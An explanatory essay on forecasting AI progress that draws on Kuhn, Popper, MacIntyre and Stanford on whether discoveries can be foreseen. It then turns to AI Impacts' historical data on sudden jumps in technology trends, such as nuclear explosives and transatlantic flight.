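# Do rapid gains in intelligence need conceptual revolutions? Unforeseen discoveries and forecasts of AI progress

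## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved quickly, and researchers disagree about what further large improvements would take. Some think these improvements need a conceptual revolution, meaning a change in a field's basic ideas or methods that makes possible results the old ideas could not reach or describe. Others think incremental improvement may be enough, meaning gains that come from refining existing ideas, combining them or applying them on a larger scale. The disagreement matters for forecasting because a forecaster can extend a trend in spending or test scores a few years ahead with some confidence, but it is much less clear how anyone could predict when someone will have a new idea. Philosophers of science and historians of technology were debating how knowledge grows long before the debate had a practical use in AI.

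### Three questions that come apart

Discussions of the subject often treat three questions as one: whether a large, fast gain in intelligence needs a new fundamental idea, whether such an idea usually brings a fast gain, and whether anyone can foresee either. An answer to one does not settle the others. Even if every sudden gain needed a new idea, most new ideas might still bring gains only slowly. When Katja Grace (2015), of the research project AI Impacts, began to list abrupt advances in technology, she left open whether they usually come from a huge intellectual insight, the discovery of a new natural phenomenon or a large upfront investment.

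Nuclear weapons are the usual example of a new idea with a sudden effect. AI Impacts calls a jump in a measured trend a discontinuity, and measures its size in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a quantity had risen by 2 units a year and then rose by 100 at once, the discontinuity would be 50 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the first nuclear weapons were a discontinuity of about 7,000 years in explosive power per kilogram.

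A new idea can also bring very little improvement at first. Copernicus moved the sun to the centre of the planetary system in 1543. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn points out in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that the new theory scarcely improved on Ptolemy's predictions of planetary positions until Kepler reworked it decades later.

For a sudden gain without a new idea, there is the steamship Great Eastern. AI Impacts (2015) estimates that she was a jump of around 400 years in the size of ships. Shipbuilders were already moving from wood to metal when her engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, "skipped ahead", as *Discontinuous Progress* puts it, and built far larger than anyone else. (A reader who counts the metal hull itself as a fundamental idea will want to move the ship to another cell of the table below. The line between a new idea and a bold use of an old one is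 a matter of judgement.)

Most research fits the last combination, gradual gain within existing ideas. Kuhn gives an example from mechanics, in which three scientists used a single law of nature to solve successive problems. Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope gains just enough speed to climb to the same height on another, and he saw that a pendulum behaves the same way. Huygens then solved the harder problem of a solid swinging body by treating it as many of Galileo's pendulums joined together. Daniel Bernoulli later found the speed of water flowing out of a tank by treating the flow like Huygens's pendulum.

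| | Sudden gain | Gradual gain |
|---|---|---|
| **New fundamental idea** | Nuclear weapons: about 7,000 years of earlier progress in power per kilogram | Sun-centred astronomy: hardly better predictions until Kepler |
| **No new fundamental idea** | The Great Eastern: around 400 years of earlier progress in ship size | Mechanics from Galileo to Bernoulli: one law, extended problem by problem |

Since every cell contains a case, neither "sudden gains need new ideas" nor "new ideas bring sudden gains" can hold as a strict rule. Four hand-picked cases don't show which combination is most common.

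We can't tell from a gain's row or column whether people foresaw it. According to AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, even physicists generally thought nuclear weapons impossible a few years before the first ones were built. Brunel's ship needed no unknown fact of nature, and anyone who had seen his plans could have predicted its size. The rise of deep learning, the family of methods behind today's leading AI systems, is a mixed case. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) dates the shift to 2013 and says mainstream researchers largely did not anticipate it, although they had been discussing the underlying ideas for decades.

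### What counts as a gain in intelligence

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple mathematical units, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. Deep learning uses networks with many layers. Training automatically changes a network's adjustable numbers, over many examples, until the network does its task better. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps, such as an addition or a multiplication.

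For AI, a gain in intelligence can mean better performance across many tasks or better performance per unit of compute, and one can happen without the other. If a company trains the same kind of network with ten times the compute, the new system will probably do better across tasks, even though the company has learned nothing about using compute well. If a researcher finds a method that reaches the old score with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled, but the public may notice nothing until somebody uses the saved compute to build a stronger system. More resources can therefore be enough for the first kind of gain, while the second requires a better method, whether the improvement in method is large or small.

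The same history can also look sudden or smooth depending on the measure. Nuclear weapons were an enormous jump in power per kilogram, but AI Impacts found no clear progress in power per dollar, though it acknowledges that the evidence is weak. One explanation it offers is that people search hard for improvements on the measures they care about most, and there are many small improvements to find, so progress on those measures tends to be steady.

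Whether progress counts as a jump also depends on the curve an analyst fits to past data. If one assumes linear or exponential growth, the largest class of Royal Navy warships shows eleven jumps of ten to a hundred years in tonnage and six in displacement between 1637 and 1876. AI Impacts also found a hyperbolic curve, which steepens faster than any exponential, on which neither measure jumps by more than ten years.

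Counting tasks produces a similar effect. Suppose a system's underlying ability starts at zero and rises by one point a year, and a hundred tasks each need an ability between 95 and 105 points. The number of tasks the system can do will stay at zero for 95 years and then rise to a hundred within ten, even though its ability grows at the same rate throughout.

A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* objects that people can make real jumps disappear by picking the time window and the metric to suit their story. The warning seems fair, and the remedy is to choose a measure that fits the question. Someone who wants to know whether a single aircraft can destroy a city needs to look at explosive power per kilogram, because a smooth trend in cost would not tell them.

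A related property, lumpiness, is the degree to which progress comes from a few large advances rather than many small ones. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *How deviant recent AI progress lumpiness* that most of the value in innovation usually comes from many small innovations. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he allows that a few bigger ones occasionally come along. Lumpiness matters to both Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, his opponent in a long debate about AI, because a team that found one very large advance might leap far ahead of all the others. A very large investment in a known method would also count as a lump, even without a new idea.

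### Kuhn's account of scientific change

Most talk of revolutions in science goes back to Kuhn. He argued against the view, which he thought scientists had absorbed from their textbooks, that science is a growing stockpile of facts, theories and methods. On that view, the historian's job is to record who added each item and what errors held up the rest. Kuhn observed that more historical research made it harder to answer simple questions such as when oxygen was discovered. He also observed that when historians studied abandoned theories closely, those theories looked no less scientific than the ones that had replaced them.

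Kuhn's alternative is a cycle. In what he called normal science, researchers build on a past achievement that their community accepts as a foundation. It must be impressive enough to draw people away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty of problems. Kuhn called it a "paradigm", a term that has come to cover the shared theories, methods and model solutions that guide a field's ordinary work. Eventually researchers meet an anomaly, a result that violates the expectations the paradigm gave them. They deal with most anomalies by ordinary means. When an especially worrying one resists those means, they may lose confidence in the paradigm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* identifies this loss of confidence with Kuhn's third stage, crisis. During a crisis, researchers propose competing versions of the theory, try almost anything and start to argue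 about fundamentals. A revolution follows if the community replaces all or part of the old paradigm with an incompatible new one.

Kuhn's definition of a revolution doesn't require it to be large or fast. He thought a revolution might involve a community of fewer than twenty-five people and look like routine progress to everyone else. Astronomers, for example, could accept X-rays as one more addition to knowledge, but for physicists who worked on radiation, the discovery upset the rules of their field. He also wrote that such changes never happen overnight, and that Copernicus had few converts for almost a century after his death. A revolution in Kuhn's sense is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that anything measurable changed quickly.

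Kuhn thought that revolutions were necessary, and his argument bears on foresight. He granted that science could in principle grow by pure addition, with each new theory explaining things that no earlier theory had addressed. But he argued that a researcher with a well-defined problem knows what kind of answer to expect and designs the instruments accordingly. A surprise can appear only where those expectations are wrong, so it must conflict with the paradigm that produced them. This argument is persuasive for surprises about nature but applies less well to engineering, where a machine can far exceed all earlier machines without contradicting any theory, as the Great Eastern did.

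The early objections to Kuhn's picture were about history and terminology, and researchers have since tested it against counts of papers and citations. In a chapter of Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), Karl Popper denied that fields normally have one dominant theory, pointing out that at least three theories of matter had competed fruitfully since antiquity. Kuhn answered in a postscript, written in 1969 for the second edition of his book, that until about 1920 no single scientific community had the theory of matter as its own subject, so there was no one group to agree on it. He also softened the role of crisis in the postscript, calling it the usual prelude to a revolution but no longer an absolute requirement, and wrote that a new instrument from a neighbouring field could also set off the change.

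The complaint about words came from Margaret Masterman, a sympathetic reader also writing in Lakatos and Musgrave, who counted at least twenty-one senses of "paradigm" in the book. Kuhn blamed most of them on inconsistencies of style and kept two. He renamed the whole set of commitments that a community shares its "disciplinary matrix", and called the concrete solved problems from which students learn to tackle new ones "exemplars".

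### Why "paradigm" is a looser word in AI

Writers on AI freely use Kuhn's vocabulary. Dhar, in *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), uses it to divide some sixty years of the field into successive paradigms. He also recalls that Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, called it a "science of the artificial" because its practitioners are trying to build something, whereas natural scientists describe the world as it is. This difference makes it less straightforward to apply Kuhn's terms to AI.

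The most careful comparison of deep learning with a Kuhnian paradigm is in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2019). It describes deep learning as a "model-type", one of several general ways of extracting patterns from data. Researchers committed to a model-type behave much like those committed to a paradigm. They focus on certain problems, consider a narrower range of solutions and build the tools that their approach needs. Deep learning also has exemplars, such as the success of a deep network in the 2012 ImageNet competition, which tested how well programs classify pictures. But a model-type, unlike a theory, does not consist of hypotheses about the world. For Kuhn, accepting Einstein's theory meant accepting that Newton's was wrong, whereas researchers can use a neural network without thinking that other model-types are false. Dotan and Milli note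 that some of these do better when data are scarce.

The looser use of "paradigm" has some support. Masterman argued that a paradigm is at bottom a device for solving puzzles that can work before any theory exists, and deep learning fits that description well. But the looser use leaves it unclear where deep learning belongs in the table. The field went through a revolution in what most researchers do all day, though much of the change in its ideas looks incremental. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* reports that most of the field had regarded deep networks as impractical to compute until graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once, removed the obstacle. Dotan and Milli add that many people credit part of the revival to a change in one simple function between the layers of the network. A person who says that AI "needs a new paradigm" could mean a new theory of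 intelligence, a new kind of program, or an old kind of program that has become practical to run, and these meanings lead to very different forecasts.

### Known and unknown unknowns

A known unknown is a question that somebody can state but not yet answer, such as how well a network would do with ten times more training compute. An unknown unknown is a fact or idea that nobody has conceived, so nobody can ask about it or give a probability to it specifically. X-rays were an unknown unknown until experiments revealed them. Kuhn says they could be discovered only because something first went wrong with normal research.

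Being wrong about something is different from never having thought of it. Physicists who believed nuclear weapons were impossible had an answer, but it was mistaken. Something no one has thought of can also become a question that people can answer. When Fresnel proposed that light is a wave, his opponent Poisson worked out that the theory implied a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a round disk. Fresnel had not anticipated the spot, but once Poisson had derived it, an experiment could test for it. The experiment found the spot, as Fresnel's theory implied.

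Forecasters can still allow for unknown unknowns, even though they cannot give odds on an idea no one has yet identified. They can check how often surprises of some general kind have upset earlier forecasts, and widen their range of dates accordingly. How much this helps depends on whether past surprises are representative of future ones.

### The main positions on AI

People who forecast AI combine these ideas in several ways. Some expect current kinds of neural networks, given more compute and data, to match or exceed people at most intellectual work. Others emphasize a steady supply of small improvements in method from many teams, and tend to expect progress without sudden leaps. A third group thinks present methods lack something basic, so human-level AI must wait for at least one conceptual revolution, which may come next year or be decades away. Others think one or two insights could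 produce a very abrupt gain, perhaps inside a single project. Finally, some expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. If that happened, adding compute might become a way to get the missing ideas.

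## Philosophical arguments about whether discoveries can be foreseen

If human-level AI depends on an idea that nobody has had yet, forecasting when it will arrive may seem hopeless. The best-known philosophical argument for this kind of pessimism comes from Karl Popper, who wanted to refute Marxism and every other theory that predicts the course of history.

### Popper's argument about future knowledge

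Popper called his target "historicism". Popper, in *La miseria del historicismo* (1972), the Spanish edition of *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), defines it as the view that the social sciences exist mainly to predict history, and that they can do so by finding the laws or trends beneath it. He conceded that the main text of the book had shown only that this is a poor method. He put the refutation in the preface, in five steps:

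1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. Nobody can predict, by any rational or scientific method, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of human history.
4. So there can be no theoretical science of history that does for history what theoretical physics does for nature.
5. So historicists have misconceived their main aim, and historicism collapses.

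Few people would dispute that knowledge changes history. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, gives antibiotics as an example, and uses Thomas Malthus to show how new knowledge can make a forecast wrong. Malthus predicted mass starvation based on the resources and population growth of his day, but he could not know what people would later learn about producing food and managing land.

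Herbert Marcuse, a philosopher in the Marxist tradition, accepted that knowledge influences history but thought observers still had some ground for prediction. In Partisan Review (1959) he argued that scientific knowledge has this influence only once a society accepts it, which happens when the knowledge fits the society's needs and abilities, and observers can watch these develop. Deep learning gives him some support, since researchers had discussed its main ideas for decades before GPUs made them practical. Someone who followed the price and power of chips could have had some sense of when those ideas would become useful. But this approach is little help with an idea that doesn't exist yet, because nobody can check whether society is ready for it.

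Popper called the second step decisive and gave a short and a long argument for it. *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes the short one in English: "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow." Anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery in full today would have made it today. Popper found this convincing but did not claim that it was a logical proof. For that he referred readers to his other writings, where he tried to show that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can scientifically predict its own future results, because it can complete the prediction only after the event, too late for it to count as one. He extended this argument to groups of predictors that forecast one another, and so to whole societies.

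The proof applies only to predictions of one's own results. A mathematics teacher can often predict what a pupil will discover next week, and a company with an unpublished result may be able to predict what its rivals will find, because they are forecasting the growth of someone else's knowledge. Nobody can predict the discoveries of humanity as a whole this way, because whatever a person already knows is part of humanity's knowledge.

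Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the short argument is true by definition and so proves very little. If "future knowledge" means whatever people will know later but don't know now, then we have none of it now. Suppose a professor tells a class that they won't know the answers to some of the exam questions, because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. His reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. Popper's definition likewise doesn't show that people will learn anything new. The article accepts that they will, but as a conjecture from past experience rather than a truth of logic. This objection seems correct, but it makes little practical difference because hardly anyone expects discoveries to stop.

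The limits Popper himself put on the argument matter more for forecasting. He said it allowed conditional predictions, such as an economist's forecast of what will happen under certain conditions. It ruled out predicting historical events only so far as new knowledge might influence them. So the premises don't support the third step if it means that we can predict nothing about history, but they do support the weaker claim that we can't predict everything important about it.

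In 1978 the philosopher Peter Urbach challenged Popper's whole case in *Is Any of Popper's Arguments against Historicism Valid?* A 2004 defence of Popper in *Synthese* answers some of the critics but concludes that his argument itself rests on a weak form of historicism. One reason to agree is that the argument applies to the coming century only if knowledge keeps growing and changing history, which we expect mainly because it has done so for a long time. Popper's case against forecasting history from its trends therefore depends on such a forecast.

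### MacIntyre and the invention of the wheel

Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the argument in *After Virtue* (1981) with an example he credits to Popper. Two people in the Old Stone Age are discussing the future, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first speaker describes a rim, spokes and a hub, finding words for them for the first time, and then realizes that he has just invented the wheel, so nobody is going to invent it later. MacIntyre concludes that predicting a radically new concept makes no sense, because the predictor has to produce the concept to make the prediction.

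He limited this to *radically* new concepts because people have predicted some inventions. Jules Verne described flying machines before anyone had built an aeroplane. MacIntyre answers that a flying machine was only a new combination of old concepts, since anyone who knows what birds and machines are can put the two together. He adds that the argument is about predictions with rational grounds, and Verne was merely foretelling.

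It is hard to tell beforehand whether a concept is radically new or a combination of existing ones. Someone in the Stone Age who had dragged a sledge and watched a log roll downhill might have combined the two to come up with the wheel. And if we decide that a concept wasn't radically new because somebody predicted it, no example could count against MacIntyre. A fairer test would be whether people could have described the invention with the ideas they already had. By that test, many important inventions, perhaps including the wheel, may turn out to be combinations.

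People can also describe an invention without knowing how to make it. Mises Wire mentions people who predicted television at the beginning of the twentieth century without understanding how to build a television set. The Stone Age speaker could likewise have predicted that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy loads, without knowing how.

MacIntyre himself gives an example of this, though he uses it to discuss decisions rather than discoveries. A chess player knows that he and his identical twin always make the same move in the same endgame. If he is told only that his twin faced this position yesterday, he can predict that he will make the same move as his twin, but not that he will move the knight. Whether we can predict an event therefore depends on how we describe it, and we may be able to predict what a discovery will do without being able to predict how it will work.

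MacIntyre also offered an argument from mathematics. He considered a hypothetical computer program that studies the present state of the subject and the talents of living mathematicians, then names unproved statements that somebody will prove within ten years. He thought this program would need a decision procedure, meaning a mechanical method that sorts provable statements from unprovable ones. The logician Alonzo Church had shown in 1936 that no such method exists for arithmetic. MacIntyre inferred that the future of mathematics is unpredictable.

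This does not follow. Church ruled out a method that gives the right answer for *every* statement, but the imagined program has to name only *some*. Church's result allows a computer to do that by brute force, at least in principle. It would go through all possible proofs in order of length, check each one mechanically and list whatever they prove. But the computer would have found the proofs itself, which brings back Popper's point that to know a result in advance is already to have it. A forecaster who accepts some errors needs even less. Mathematicians can judge that a conjecture is probably true and within reach, and be right more often than not, without any decision procedure.

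MacIntyre said he could not make sense of the suggestion that what is unpredictable now might become predictable, but he acknowledged that he had no proof it never could.

### Content, effect, date and rate

A forecaster might try to predict a discovery's content (how it will work), its effect (what it will make possible), its date, or the rate at which researchers in a field make discoveries of that kind. The examples in the table are about an imaginary method that would let a neural network learn from less data.

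| What the forecaster predicts | Example | Do Popper's and MacIntyre's arguments exclude it? |
|---|---|---|
| Content | A complete description of the method | Yes, because anyone who can give it already has the method |
| Effect | Some method will let a network reach today's scores with a tenth of the examples | No |
| Date | Someone will find such a method before 2035 | No, though the evidence may be poor |
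| Rate | Researchers will halve the number of examples needed every three years | No |

Even the content of a discovery is partly predictable when the discovery falls within an existing theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* recounts how nineteenth-century astronomers found Uranus departing from its expected orbit. Adams and Leverrier each assumed that Newton's mechanics was correct and calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to cause the departure. Galle then found Neptune there. The calculation was a prediction rather than the discovery itself, because nobody had seen the planet and the astronomers could still have been wrong. MacIntyre would presumably say that one more planet was not a radically new concept.

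Predictions of effect are coherent but not necessarily true. For example, people can specify a machine that runs forever without fuel, but the laws of physics forbid it. Birds were useful evidence about flying machines because they showed that an object heavier than air can fly. Similarly, the human brain shows that a physical system can do what people do, but not that anyone will build another such system soon or with current methods.

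Researchers may also foresee one effect of a discovery and miss a more important one. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked whether logic has a decision procedure. Logicians knew that the answer would matter but not what it would be, so Alan Turing's 1936 answer, which agreed with Church's, resolved a known unknown. To reach it, Turing described a single machine that could carry out any calculation. Hilbert and Ackermann had not asked for such a machine, but it became a foundation of computer science.

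The dates of discoveries are harder to foresee. On the morning of 19 September 1994 the mathematician Andrew Wiles was close to giving up on his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem when he suddenly saw how to repair it. Nobody knew more about the problem than he did, yet he could not tell how near he was. This is weak evidence that dates of discovery are unknowable, though some people treat it as proof. Wiles was deciding whether to carry on, not estimating a probability. Forecasts can also be useful without getting every date right. If someone gives each of a hundred unsolved problems a 10 per cent chance of being solved within five years, and mathematicians solve about ten of them in that time, the forecasts were informative even though no one knew which ten it would be.

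MacIntyre accepts that people can predict something about the rate of discovery. One statistical regularity he thinks we can rely on is that a well-defined problem is more likely to be solved early when more qualified scientists work on it. He also thinks researchers can explain why some periods produced more discoveries than others.

An average rate of discovery is a better guide to the next decade when progress is less lumpy, meaning that it comes from many small discoveries rather than a few large ones. Suppose discoveries arrive independently and at a constant average rate. If a field averages a hundred small discoveries a decade, the standard deviation is the square root of 100, or 10, so the field will usually make between 80 and 120. If another field averages one very large discovery a decade, it has about a 37 per cent chance of making none in the next decade and a 26 per cent chance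 of making two or more. Both fields might progress equally fast over several centuries, but forecasters could confidently predict only the first field's progress over the next decade. Both calculations assume that the average will stay the same, and an unknown unknown could change it.

### Stanford's problem of unconceived alternatives

Popper and MacIntyre tried to show by logic that people cannot foresee new ideas. The philosopher Kyle Stanford looked instead at the history of science. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) he points out that scientists often choose a theory by testing the explanations they can think of and accepting the one that survives. This works only if they have thought of the right explanation. Stanford argues that past scientists repeatedly failed to conceive of theories that their evidence supported equally well and that later scientists came to accept. He infers that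 today's scientists are probably in the same position, and calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives.

His main cases come from nineteenth-century theories of heredity. In 1868 Charles Darwin proposed pangenesis, the theory that every part of the body throws off tiny particles, or gemmules, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. In the offspring, the gemmules develop into parts like the ones they came from. On this theory, a child has its mother's eyes because gemmules from her eyes entered the egg.

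Darwin assumed that features of a parent's body help to cause the same features in the child. Stanford argues that he never conceived that both might have a common cause. Hereditary material could pass down the generations and shape the mother's eyes and later the child's, without anything passing from her eyes to the child. Two photographs might likewise look the same because somebody copied one from the other or because both are prints from one negative, and we can't tell which from the resemblance alone. Darwin's cousin Francis Galton developed a common-cause theory in the 1870s, after transfusing blood between rabbits of different colours and finding no effect on their young. Modern genetics also explains family resemblance mainly by a common cause.

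It's debatable whether Darwin's evidence supported pangenesis and a common cause equally. Like many naturalists of his time, he believed reports that parents pass on some effects of using or not using their organs. Pangenesis explains these reports directly, and a common cause doesn't. So Darwin had a reason to prefer his own theory, even though later biologists rejected most of the reports. Stanford's case seems weaker if the evidence includes everything Darwin took to be true than if it is only that offspring resemble their parents.

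Scientific realists, who think successful theories are at least roughly true, also reply that Darwin was one man and that Galton had the missing idea within a few years. A community searches more widely than any of its members, and the scientific community is now much larger and has better instruments. Stanford answers that the modern system of grants and peer review may discourage scientists from exploring unorthodox theories. Realists also argue that a new theory often keeps part of the old one. Darwin was right that parents transmit something material to their offspring, but wrong about where it comes from. Stanford objects that we can identify the lasting parts only in hindsight.

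These arguments don't settle whether engineers need the missing theory. Breeders improved sheep and cattle for generations before anyone understood heredity. If AI developers are in a similar position, there may well be an unconceived theory of intelligence, but they may make a great deal of progress without it. If they are more like doctors treating infections before anyone knew about bacteria, lacking the theory could hold them back for a long time.

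Unconceived alternatives also make it difficult to say how confident anyone should be. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two explanations a 45 per cent chance and reserves 10 per cent for "something nobody has thought of". The forecaster then sees evidence that had a probability of 0.2 if the first explanation is true and 0.02 if the second is. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of each explanation is proportional to its old probability multiplied by the probability of the evidence if that explanation is true. These products are 0.09 for the first explanation and 0.009 for the second. The forecaster can't do the same calculation for an unknown explanation, because there is no way to work out how probable it would make the evidence. If that probability were 0.02, the first explanation would end up with a probability of about 89 per cent. If it were 1, the figure would be about 45 per cent.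 Past surprises may help the forecaster to choose the original 10 per cent, but they are much less help in estimating how probable the evidence would be under an unknown explanation.

Stanford infers from past failures of imagination that more will follow, without claiming to know what they will be. This is a forecast of a rate. Anyone who accepts it accepts that we can reason about unknown unknowns as a group, and so can't easily claim, as some of Popper's followers do, that every forecast involving an undiscovered idea is meaningless.

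### Popper's argument against AI forecasts

Some critics use Popper's argument to dismiss all forecasts of advanced AI. They rely on the distinction between prediction and prophecy that the physicist David Deutsch draws in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). In Russian roulette, the player knows how many chambers and bullets there are and can calculate the odds. The critics argue that nobody knows how many ideas are still missing for human-level AI or how hard they are to find, so any stated probability is only a guess.

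This assumes that ideas are missing, which is one of the main points in dispute. Someone who expects current kinds of neural networks to need only more compute and data will instead make a forecast about money, chips and electricity. Even if an idea is missing, Popper's argument rules out describing it completely in advance, but not forecasting what effect it will have or when it will be found.

The argument would also make confident scepticism as unjustified as confident prophecy, because if nobody can say anything about when the idea will come, nobody can say that it won't come in the next ten years. People also have to reason about other events that have no exact precedent. For example, two nuclear-armed states have never fought a total war with each other, but few people would conclude that the probability of such a war is meaningless or that governments have no reason to prepare for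 one.

Forecasters can go further and extrapolate an aggregate trend without knowing the ideas behind it. If researchers have made training more efficient at a steady rate for years, through many methods that nobody listed in advance, a forecaster can expect the rate to continue without predicting the next methods. Numerical models can also include an allowance for insights that nobody has had yet. Like the chess player who expects to make his brother's move, the forecaster predicts a discovery without specifying its content.

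I think this is a good answer to the charge of incoherence, but it leaves the forecaster with a different problem.

Popper distinguished trends from laws of nature, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. A law holds universally, whereas a trend is a fact about what has happened at a particular time and place. A trend can stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change. Popper gave technical progress as an example of a trend that people confuse with a law. He accepted that trends exist and can be useful to observe, but thought a trend must be explained before anyone can base a prediction on it. Astronomers can predict eclipses because the solar system is isolated and its movements repeat, but human society is neither isolated nor repetitive.

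A careful forecaster will therefore predict that training will keep becoming more efficient if spending and the supply of researchers keep growing, and if the remaining improvements are no harder to find than the earlier ones. People can investigate these conditions, but not a condition that nobody has noticed. Suppose that all the past improvements came from working out the consequences of a single old idea. The trend would look equally strong every year until the consequences ran out, and the data might not show how many were left.

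The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule that gives a rough estimate of how likely a trend is to continue. It assumes that the trend has some fixed chance of surviving each year, and that every value of that chance is equally likely before we see any data. If the trend has already lasted *n* years, the probability that it will last another *m* is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1). A ten-year trend then has a 92 per cent chance of lasting one more year, but only a 52 per cent chance of lasting another ten. The rule requires no knowledge of what might end the trend, so it gives the same odds whether the trend's cause is well understood or unknown. A forecaster who knows something about the causes should therefore adjust the result.

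A forecast can also change the conditions it depends on. McDonough observes that when Marx published his account of capitalism's weaknesses, he gave capitalists the chance to correct them. Publishing a trend in AI could instead help the trend continue, if investors believe in it and pay for the compute it requires.

An unforeseen change can speed up progress as well as slow it. Malthus was wrong because later discoveries increased the food supply beyond anything he had reason to expect. An unforeseen obstacle could end a trend in AI early, or an unforeseen idea could make it steeper. The possibility of such surprises is therefore not, on its own, a reason to forecast later dates.

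## Sudden jumps in the history of technology

An unforeseen idea can make a trend steeper, so forecasters want to know how often technologies have jumped ahead of their trends and how often a new idea was the reason. AI Impacts collected evidence on both questions from cases ranging from the Egyptian pyramids to chess programs. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) summarizes the findings.

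### How AI Impacts measured a jump

The researchers started with around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have improved abruptly. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, some suggestions came from friends, some from strangers hoping to collect a bounty, and some from searching Google Images for graphs with a sudden rise. The researchers then chose specific metrics and looked for historical data. For the cotton gin, which removes seeds from cotton, the metric could be the weight of cotton one worker cleans in a day, the cost of cleaning a dollar's worth, or the number of injuries. Their choice of metrics depended heavily on the data they could find. They had not finished investigating about fifty of the suggestions.

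They left out metrics that someone could invent just to show a jump. One of their examples is weekly seltzer deliveries from a particular grocery shop to Grace's street, over the period when her household discovered that the shop had the cheapest seltzer.

The researchers measured a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate, minus the years that had actually passed. Suppose a quantity had been rising by 2 a year, stood at 600 five years ago, and now reaches 800. The rise of 200 equals 100 years of earlier progress and took five years, so the jump is 95 years. By this measure, a technology that stands still for a century and then catches up with its earlier trend all at once has not jumped.

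They assumed that each trend was a straight line or exponential unless it was very clearly something else. They classed a jump of at least 100 years as large and one of 10 to 100 years as moderate. Finally, a researcher judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the departure to be surprising. If it was, they called the jump "robust".

### What the study found

Grace reports ten events that caused large, robust jumps and five that caused moderate, robust ones. Another 48 events put some metric at least ten years ahead of the best guess, but the earlier data were so noisy, short or sparse that this was not very remarkable. (Her post opens by counting 37 trends, but its summary and the project's main page both count 38, and the percentages use 38.)

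About 32 per cent of the trends had at least one large, robust jump, and 53 per cent had a jump of some kind. The researchers looked for trends that might contain jumps, so these figures do not show how common jumps are in technology generally. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) therefore calls the results a "loose upper bound" for similar trends. There is a smaller bias in the other direction, because the researchers studied some trends for only part of their history and could have missed jumps in the rest.

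Grace nevertheless came to think that jumps were more common than she had believed. Many of the suggested jumps turned out not to be jumps, but the team also found several in places where it hadn't been looking.

Large, robust jumps made up an average of only 14 per cent of the total progress in a trend, even though the sample was chosen for abruptness.

### The arithmetic for explosives

The nuclear case shows how much these figures depend on small choices. The metric is the relative effectiveness factor, the weight of TNT needed to do the same job as one unit weight of the explosive. In round numbers, the best explosives went from 0.5 to 2 over about 1,000 years, which is one doubling every 500 years. In 1945 the plutonium bomb Fat Man reached about 4,500. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes log₂(4,500 / 2) ≈ 11.1 doublings, or roughly 5,600 years of progress at the earlier rate.

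AI Impacts gets about 7,000 years because it uses less rounded inputs. It starts the old trend at 0.5 in the year 800 and ends it at 1.85 in 1942, which gives slightly under 1.9 doublings in 1,142 years, or about 605 years per doubling. At that rate, the bomb's 11.2 doublings would have taken about 6,800 years. An earlier version of the calculation, in Grace (2015), gave "something like 6000 years".

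All of these estimates assume exponential progress. If the rounded trend were linear instead, explosives would have gained 1.5 points in 1,000 years, and the bomb would have come about three million years early. The jump was huge by any of these estimates, but no single one deserves much weight.

Years of progress can also mislead when we compare technologies. The Pyramid of Djoser, at 62.5 metres, was less than five times as tall as the tallest earlier structure in the data, while Fat Man was over two thousand times as effective as the best earlier explosive. But the pyramid scores higher, at about 8,500 years, because buildings had hardly been getting taller before it.

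### What caused the ten large jumps

Grace did not settle what usually causes jumps, but her notes are detailed enough to sort the cases roughly by cause. The jump sizes below are AI Impacts' estimates.

| Event | Jump in years | Likely main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | 8,500 | Money or will |
| Great Eastern, 1858 | 400 | Money or will |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | 2,100 | Threshold, with persistence |
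| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | 1,300 | Threshold, with persistence |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | 230 | Money or will |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | 350 | Threshold |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | 130 | Unclear: demand and a new design theory |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | 7,000 | New physical principle |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | 500 | Threshold |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | 140 | New physical principle |

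The transatlantic flight is the clearest case of a threshold. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could do about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But early aeroplanes could fly only a few hundred feet, so improvements in their speed had no effect on the Atlantic record for sixteen years. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in about 16 hours in 1919, at some four times the speed of the fastest liner, all of that improvement appeared in the record at once.

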